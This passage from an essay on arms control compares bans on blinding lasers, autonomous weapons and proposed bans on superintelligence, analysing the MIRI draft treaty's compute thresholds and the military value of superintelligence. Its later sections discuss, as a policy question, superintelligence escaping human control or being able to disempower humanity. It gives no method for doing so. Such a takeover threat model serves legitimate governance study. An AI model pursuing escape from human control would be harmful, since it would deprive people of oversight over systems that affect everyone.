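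The disapproval was mild. According to Abramson, the parties expressed "regret" in their final report and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, while some other delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. If a government can leave and face little more than criticism, other governments that feel threatened will notice that they could do the same.

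On balance, the pessimistic reading explains the withdrawals better, though it is too simple to call the mines "unnecessary". Stigma gave states another reason not to have mines, and for nearly three decades most members thought that the stigma and the harm to civilians outweighed the mines' modest value. The five states that withdrew changed their minds when they began to expect a war on their own territory against an enemy that the treaty did not bind. They did not argue that mines were harmless, but they could claim that they would lay them more carefully than the armies whose conduct had led to the ban. They would have good reason to map minefields on their own land, although Blagden's study suggests that this is hard to do under fire.

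Being legally bound made some difference even to the governments that left the treaty. They announced their withdrawals, waited six months and did not openly use or make mines in the meantime. Lithuania's defence ministry put off official talks on buying or producing mines until its exit took effect. Syria and Russia, by contrast, stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention and denied using gas. When members leave a treaty openly, their neighbours at least get warning, but six months is little time to prepare for a weapon more dangerous than a mine.

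## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: bans sought before use

At a 1995 conference, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army was known to have used in battle. The same conference could not agree to ban landmines, and any member could have blocked either ban. In 2013 the members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, but they still have no treaty text.

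### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A stronger beam could burn a soldier's retina from far away, faster than he could blink. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution for an international Red Cross conference. It would have condemned blinding lasers for causing unnecessary suffering. The two countries also raised the matter at the UN General Assembly that year and the next.

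They got little response. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who worked on the ban, recalled that most states knew nothing about the technology and thought it was science fiction. Many others were indifferent to a problem that nobody had shown to be urgent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) collected research on blindness and held several expert meetings. Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind later joined the campaign.

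Defenders of the weapon could say that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing him, much as Senator Reed had defended gas in the 1920s. Campaigners replied that doctors cannot repair a burned retina and that sudden blindness causes lasting psychological harm. Three supporters of a ban pointed out in 1992 that, although many countries still executed criminals, none blinded them as a punishment.

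Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two types of laser that could blind people, including China's ZM-87. Doswald-Beck thought the advertisements helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer assume that such weapons were decades away. The Pentagon had its own research programme and had resisted a ban, but Human Rights Watch lobbied hard in Washington. That year the Defense Secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers intended to blind and supported the negotiations, and the Pentagon cancelled its programme. The CCW's members adopted the ban in October, nine years after the Swedish and Swiss proposal.

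The resulting protocol forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they also have other combat functions. States may not transfer them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes, a common threshold for legal blindness.

Because the rule depends on what a laser is designed to do, it permits most military lasers. A rangefinder that accidentally blinds someone is lawful, and so is a laser meant to damage an enemy's optical equipment, though armies must take precautions to avoid blinding people. Dazzlers are lawful because their effect is temporary, but the distinction is not sharp, since a beam that dazzles at a kilometre may burn an eye at fifty metres. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring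 the eyes of two airmen, which China denied.

The protocol also has no inspections, and it does not forbid states to develop or store blinding lasers. It required little by the standard of Downs and colleagues, since the American programme was small and armies kept the lasers they relied on. The United States probably had more to lose than most countries if cheap blinding weapons spread, because it relied heavily on pilots. Still, two governments with a product or a programme accepted the ban, so it required more of them than a ban on a weapon that did not exist would have.

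### Creating outrage before there are victims

Campaigns against a weapon usually draw on evidence of the harm it has done to people. When there are no victims yet, campaigners have to create outrage by other means, which some scholars call constructing shock. They usually do this by analogy. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which compared lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. The comparison was easy to grasp because both weapons injured the eyes, and it linked lasers to a weapon that states had already banned.

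Whether early bans are worth seeking depends partly on what happens if they fail. In a seminar at the University of Oxford, the researcher Neil Renic distinguished rules made before a weapon is used in battle from rules made during its early use or after long use. Many critics think rules made before use are futile because nobody can predict how a weapon will develop. Defenders reply that even a failed rule gives later negotiators something to build on. They mainly cite explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers.

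Exploding bullets are their best evidence. Engineers designed the first ones to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 there were versions that burst inside a human body. Russia offered to give them up if others did, and in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 states renounced exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. In the 1890s Britain began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded on impact instead of exploding. Ministers told Parliament that this made them legal, but had trouble answering the charge that the bullets violated the spirit of the declaration.

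At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that an army needed expanding bullets against "a savage", who he said would keep charging after being shot. The head of the commission replied that the proposed ban used much the same language as a declaration Britain had already approved. Britain accepted the ban by 1907, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets.

The earlier rule helped by making the British position embarrassing. But other governments also supported the ban because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain, which had armed its troops with the bullets. These rivals already wanted the ban, and the earlier rule gave them a respectable argument for it.

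The record on bombing is much less encouraging. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons lapsed, and governments never adopted the air warfare rules drafted in 1923. Defenders of early rules note that when France bombed German factories in 1915, it felt obliged to explain that they were making poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned air raids in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law in judging the atomic bombings. These cases suggest that the idea of a limit survived, but it did very little for the people in the bombed cities. The rules that states agreed in 1977 probably owed more to the Second World War than to the balloon ban.

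Poison gas, which is not one of the three cases, gives the claim some independent support. The 1899 declaration failed, but it made the wider ban of 1921–22 easier to accept.

The claim is hard to test because it sets no deadline. States took 78 years to agree on rules for bombing, and over a period that long, some later rule will nearly always appear that can be credited to the first. A fair test would compare weapons that had failed early rules with similar weapons that had none, but there are too few of either. It seems safe to say that early rules make later ones easier to negotiate, but it is much less certain that they restrain armies in the meantime. The argument also assumes there will be time for a second attempt, which campaigners against superintelligence do not expect.

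### From toy guns to *Slaughterbots*

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked the computer scientist Stuart Russell to support a campaign against "killer robots". Its letter, he recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell now thinks it was wrong to emphasize such errors, because American and British diplomats could answer that software would identify targets more accurately than soldiers and so protect civilians. The campaign against blinding lasers objected to what the weapon did when it worked properly, so it was not open to this reply.

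Russell made a different argument to the CCW's members in 2015. He said that a drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million such drones. Since nobody would need to steer each one, a small group could use them as a weapon of mass destruction. Even powerful states would therefore be safer if nobody had them. He compared this to the reasoning behind Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and the British did not.

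That July, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. In 2017 Russell and others released *Slaughterbots*, a short film designed to shock, in which tiny drones murder politicians and students. Millions of people watched it. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

A UN report found that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, three years after the ambassador spoke. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. People can easily control a new technology but struggle to know what needs controlling, and by the time the harm is clear, they depend on it.

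### Defining the weapon and human control

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. For years they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The United States defined it broadly, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. China proposed a list of defining features, one of which was that the weapon could not be switched off. A ban using the British or Chinese definition would have covered almost no weapon that an army might want.

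In 2023 the members asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

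The international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that this settles much. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". As Sari explains in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this phrase limited the definition to parts the weapon needed to work. It excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, any sensor or computer in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it is capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. The reference to loss of life, read literally, may also exclude a system that only wounds people or destroys vehicles.

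States also disagree about how much control a person must keep. The ICRC and many governments want "meaningful human control", while American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate over a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Three simple cases show why the wording is hard to settle:

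- a pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres
- an operator marks an area on a map and lets a drone attack any tank it recognises there within the next hour
- software proposes hundreds of targets a day, and an officer approves each one after a glance

Only the second is clearly autonomous under the September definition. But the officer in the third may exercise less judgement than the operator in the second, who at least knows that the area contains only enemy tanks. An American missile strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the danger. It destroyed a school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that attributed the strike to out-of-date data in Maven,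 an AI system the Pentagon uses to identify targets. If that is right, a ban on weapons that act without human intervention would not have covered the strike, because people still took part in the decision.

More specific rules could avoid some of this argument. The ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous systems designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous systems could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. The ICRC has also long recommended limits on how long a system may operate and over how large an area. A commander could follow such limits more easily than an instruction to keep "meaningful" control. Outsiders would still have trouble checking compliance, since the wreckage of a drone rarely shows who or what chose the target.

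### Ukraine and the demand for autonomy

Most drones in Ukraine still have a human pilot who steers by radio, and both sides jam the signal. Software that can keep following a target after the signal fails therefore gives an army an immediate advantage, and letting the software find the target too is a fairly short step. In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using Saker Scout drones, which their makers said could attack Russian vehicles without a human operator. Autonomy could also let one soldier operate many drones, which matters to an army short of soldiers.

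How often such attacks happen is uncertain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that can strike independently have been used only in select instances so far. A ban would still come before wide use, though not before first use.

The Pentagon is preparing to use autonomous weapons more widely. It plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the Pentagon has already set up a working group on these weapons. Once the command has its own staff and budget, it will give the United States another reason to resist limits, much as the gas departments of the American and British armies fought to survive after the First World War.

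### The decision of November 2026

The expert group's report was supposed to prepare for negotiations, but it had already lost some of its content. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a press report, which cited anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the September talks revising the group's text and removed a requirement that armies operate these systems in a "predictable and reliable" way. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

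On 22 October, an Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny. Britain did not support the Irish statement.

The opponents say that existing law is enough. The United States prefers voluntary standards and would leave each state to apply the law of war to its own weapons. Russia argues that this law already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The legal argument has some force, since the law of war forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But that law also bound armies that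 used gas or laid mines, and states still thought specific rules were needed. The opponents also have another motive, since they are among the countries developing the weapons.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed and fits the result. At the start of the week, most states favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday, they were offering to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

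The agreed mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to write a text. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. They have not agreed that the text must forbid anything, and any member can still block it. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". It is a step forward in that governments had never before agreed to produce an instrument, but the states that oppose binding rules conceded only two more years of talks.

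Supporters could bypass the opponents. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to a clause in the CCW that lets a majority of its members call a negotiating conference, though members might still insist on consensus once it met. Wan and colleagues prefer a separate process with a deadline and majority voting, like the one that produced the cluster munitions treaty. JURIST cites a campaign count of 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, so there are probably enough to write a treaty, but most of the leading developers of the weapons would not join at the start. Supporters would hope to stigmatise autonomous weapons, as the landmine treaty did for mines, but recent withdrawals from that treaty suggest that such a stigma can fail when a government expects to be invaded.

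### Why only one attempt succeeded

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Limited, and armies could keep dazzlers | High and rising, especially where radio links fail |
| Clarity of the line | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Depends on software and on how a person uses it |
| Possessors | A few research programmes and early products | More than a dozen developers, many using civilian parts |
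| Verification | None, though many eye injuries would attract notice | A strike looks much the same whoever chose the target |
| Stigma | Close resemblance to gas and to cruel punishment | Unease about machines that kill, against claims of greater accuracy |

The consensus rule explains less of the difference than campaigners suggest, because the same rule applied in 1995 and did not stop the laser protocol. The rule lets states that want a weapon veto a ban, so it matters only when some state wants the weapon enough to use the veto. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also got far more attention than the opponents of lasers had. They had a famous film and the support of thousands of scientists and, eventually, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope.

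The vague line has delayed the talks, but two months after governments agreed on a definition in September 2026, Russia and the United States still would not accept a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A lack of verification probably isn't decisive either. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control treaties they examined, dating from 1817 to 2021, had no oversight. States often sign limits they cannot check when they care little about the weapon or expect to notice its use. Military value therefore seems to be the main obstacle, and governments that value the weapon can cite the unclear line as a respectable reason for delay.

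Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his list of conditions to these systems and thought states were unlikely to accept a ban soon. He has been right so far, as has Crootof, who predicted much the same in 2015, but predictions that states will not ban a weapon usually are. Watts's main reason was uncertainty about how effective autonomous weapons would be. Armies are now more certain that they are useful, but resistance to a ban has continued. His reason is also hard to reconcile with the laser ban, which governments accepted while they were unsure what the weapon could do.

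Timing helped the campaign against blinding lasers. The weapons went on sale early in 1995, which convinced ministries that the threat was real, and states adopted the ban within months, before any army relied on them. Governments spent most of the equivalent period for autonomous weapons arguing about definitions. That period probably ran from the mid-2010s, when researchers such as Russell could show that all the parts existed, to the war in Ukraine.

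A narrower ban would look more like the laser protocol. In 2019 a group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons met at the physicist Max Tegmark's house and considered a minimum size and explosive charge, modelled on the 400-gram limit of 1868. This would have outlawed swarms of small drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell considered it better than nothing, but wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that he feared it would concede the principle that machines may choose whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons. The war in Ukraine has since made it harder to persuade states to accept the compromise, because small, cheap drones are now among the weapons that armies most want.

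## Superintelligence: what a ban would prohibit

A ban on superintelligence has to describe something nobody has yet built, whereas diplomats discussing autonomous weapons could study drones that armies were already using. Some proposals state a principle and leave the details to governments. The most detailed proposal would forbid the training of many AI systems that few people consider dangerous, in order to keep developers well short of superintelligence.

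### The proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed it when CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

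Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He is right that the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. But it would work as a ban until scientists agreed, and the Statement does not name anyone to judge whether they do.

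In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement to "trust but verify". Each party would make sure that nobody developed superintelligence on its territory. The parties could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who tried to develop it.

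ControlAI does not want to stop AI in general. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the group by Leahy and Alfour, opposes a ban on new American data centres because developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing centres. Miotti's essay sets no numerical limit, but his earlier treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have banned AI systems developed with more than an agreed amount of computing.

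Legislators have introduced bills with the same aim. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Their bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), it has little chance in a Republican Congress. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

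The most complete text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think the halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement, and they describe its numbers as guesses.

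### What the MIRI draft forbids

Under Article I, a party may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to. It must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, and it may not permit activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. It must also help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the agreement. Those countries would lose access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

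This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think the stronger promise is necessary because a single superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. They think a superintelligence treaty could not survive one failure, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived four states building nuclear weapons outside it.

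Articles II and IV of the draft define the promise numerically, sorting AI training runs by how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, which gradually adjust the model's internal settings.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques and obtains written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
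| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit was already low when the researchers chose it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than ten times the limit, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The Washington treaty made navies scrap ships, but under the ban companies could keep and run these models, with only modest retraining. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine.

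Article V would require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. This threshold is meant to fit the draft's training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could carry out a small training run in secret, but a forbidden one would take impractically long.

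Article VIII restricts research, which arms treaties seldom do. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, does not mention it. The draft would restrict work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or that need far less computing
- ways to train AI across scattered, unmonitored sites or to evade the limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

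The technical body would classify each restricted research topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and could not fund, host, publish or teach prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

That exception would be hard to apply, because a faster way to train a model for drug discovery may also speed up the training of general models. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But governments controlled most nuclear weapons research at the time, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to train AI.

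The draft restricts civilian AI along with military AI to escape the dead zone that Coe and Vaynman described. Governments would have to decide whether better civilian AI is easier to give up than motor vehicles would have been between the world wars.

### Defining something nobody has built

All the proposals define superintelligence by what it could do, but they set very different standards. The standard in the Statement's preamble is "essentially all cognitive tasks" (quoted in thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*), while in the institute's announcement it is "most". The American bill, as its sponsors summarise it, sets the lowest standard (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

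| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement, preamble | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Statement, announcement (Hardin) | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| ControlAI (Miotti) | AI vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions |
| American bill (Sanders and Casar) | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to, or that could disempower humanity |
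| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |

Leading models already match or exceed most people at a broad range of tasks, so a court could decide that the American bill bans products now on sale. The MIRI definition avoids this problem, but no regulator could safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity, and conclusive proof would come too late for the regulator to act.

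A wider ban on all AI would be no clearer. Scharre and Lamberth remark that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". AI is a loose name for many kinds of software, and Scher and colleagues admit that their definition may include a spellchecker.

American politics has made the vocabulary more confusing. In September 2026 President Trump announced at the United Nations that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026). An executive order later that month told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. To an American official who follows the order, a "ban on superintelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI, including chatbots. A treaty could still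 define the word more narrowly, but the order makes that definition more important.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They therefore limit training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. The draft connects these limits to the ban by requiring the parties to presume that a developer who breaks them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

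Other treaties have also used a number as a proxy for what worried governments. The St Petersburg Declaration banned exploding projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Such limits leave less to argue about, but a precise rule can still fail to cover what it was meant to prevent. The gas declaration of 1899 clearly covered shells but did not mention gas released from cylinders. Similarly, a limit on the computing used in training would not cover a system that became more capable by using more computing on each answer, or one built with a new method that needed little computing.

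### How a fixed threshold loses its force

The effect of 400 grams of explosive changes slowly, but researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a run at a fixed computing threshold will produce a model that would have needed rᵗ times as much computing at the start.

Scher and colleagues put r at 3, citing research by Ho and colleagues (2024) on past progress. After three years, the threshold would admit 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, times as much effective training. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be as effective as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The multiple after three years would be 8 if r were 2, and 125 if r were 5.

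The rule on chips would weaken at the same pace. At the start, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to produce a model of the forbidden size. Three years later, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 27 days.

The coalition could respond by lowering its limits threefold every year, but the largest undeclared cluster allowed would then shrink from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one after three years and 0.07 after five. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so after five years an ordinary home computer would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

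They therefore regard the research restrictions as essential. If those restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the original threshold would allow only about 2.2 times as much effective training after three years. The numerical limit is the clearest part of the draft, but how long it works depends on the research rules, which are the vaguest.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery on that scale might leave the coalition without the time to adjust that a steady decline would allow.

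### Adjusting the limit, and other ways to draw it

Under the draft, the technical body can test models trained within the limits and can propose new thresholds. In an emergency its director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the change.

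Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it only prevents a formal decision to do so. A fixed threshold permits more capable systems as methods improve, so a government that wanted more freedom could veto every attempt to tighten the threshold. Drafters could remove this advantage by making the threshold fall each year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged.

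*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version from If Anyone Builds It, would let a council of fifteen change a threshold by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and all the parties together would elect the other ten members. No single government could block a tighter limit. But the United States and China would have to let other countries outvote them on a technology in which they lead, and neither seems likely to agree.

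A ban could instead depend on tests of ability. The federal agency in the American bill would check advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Testing addresses the danger more directly than counting operations, and it would spare large models that proved harmless. However, a developer has to build at least part of a system before anyone can test it. Tests can also miss abilities that users later bring out with new prompts. The bill would have the agency supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which assumes that people could still switch it off.

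The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches in a milder form. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities and gives its developer extra duties, but the developer can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law addresses. This arrangement suits a law that regulates models after developers have built them, but it is less suitable for a ban if one mistake could be irreversible.

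Drafters could also define the offence by its purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Some companies say they want to build superintelligence. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the company "a superintelligence research company". But a company could easily stop using the word and carry on with the same work. A purpose-based ban would also miss the accident that Scher and colleagues fear, in which a developer who wants only a better assistant might create a superintelligence by training a larger model. A waterworks that buys more chlorine does not create a chemical weapon by accident in this way.

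### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

The MIRI draft covers governments' own programmes. Article I binds each party itself, and the training limits apply to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft contains no general exemption for defence or intelligence work. Armed forces could still use existing models and build autonomous weapons with AI trained within the limits, so the ban would not affect most current military AI.

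Article VII allows less intrusive monitoring at facilities that matter to national security, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues want to make the agreement easier to accept for armed forces and intelligence agencies, which they expect would rather have no monitoring. But they insist that someone must still check that these data centres are not doing forbidden work, and they warn that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair.

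The other proposals are less explicit about whether they would bind governments. The Statement calls for a prohibition without distinguishing companies from governments. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing such a technology, which implies that governments would be bound too. Sanders and Casar would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but the summary of their bill does not mention the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so whether the bill binds these bodies could depend on how it defines "entity". British statutes likewise bind the Crown, including government departments and the armed forces, only if they say so or clearly imply it.

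Existing AI law is a poor model for how a ban should treat military and national security uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. These exemptions made it easier for governments to accept rules written mainly to protect people's safety and rights.

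An exemption of this kind would do far more damage to a ban on superintelligence. If the danger is that nobody could control the system, it makes little difference whether a company or an army builds it. A ban on companies alone could also push the work into secret government laboratories. Arms control treaties are the better model for the wording because they usually bind armed forces, which they are meant to restrain. Even clear wording may not control an intelligence agency. The CIA kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon had ordered them destroyed.

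## Superintelligence: military value against fear of losing control

The prospects of a ban depend heavily on whether governments expect superintelligence to win their wars or to escape their control. Those that expect it to win wars will look for a way around a ban, even one that carefully covers their armed forces and intelligence agencies, while those that expect to lose control of it have little reason to want it. Nobody can test either expectation before a superintelligence exists.

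### The expected advantage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that superintelligence would have enormous military value. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for instance by wrecking their power and water systems in one cyberattack, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons. Its AI might track hidden submarines, find every mobile missile launcher, or design a missile defence that worked.

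States value superintelligence above any single weapon because it would speed up all later military research. Suppose a developer builds an AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if research overall became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival could close.

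No weapon in the historical cases was expected to give as large a military advantage as superintelligence. The naval powers could cap battleships in 1922 because a proportional cut left their ranking unchanged. A state that expected to reach superintelligence first would give up a chance of permanent supremacy by accepting a ban, and it is hard to think of a ratio of permitted capabilities that would compensate it.

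Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call a voluntary moratorium implausible. Its supporters want work to stop when a model shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects neither the United States nor China to accept any limit on superintelligence, particularly while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several private companies have similar ambitions. A limit would hurt the many AI companies Ferguson invests in, but plenty of people without such investments share his expectation.

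### What present systems can do

Governments can judge from existing systems as well as forecasts. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a margin of error running from three months to thirteen. The gain was mainly in exploiting known flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

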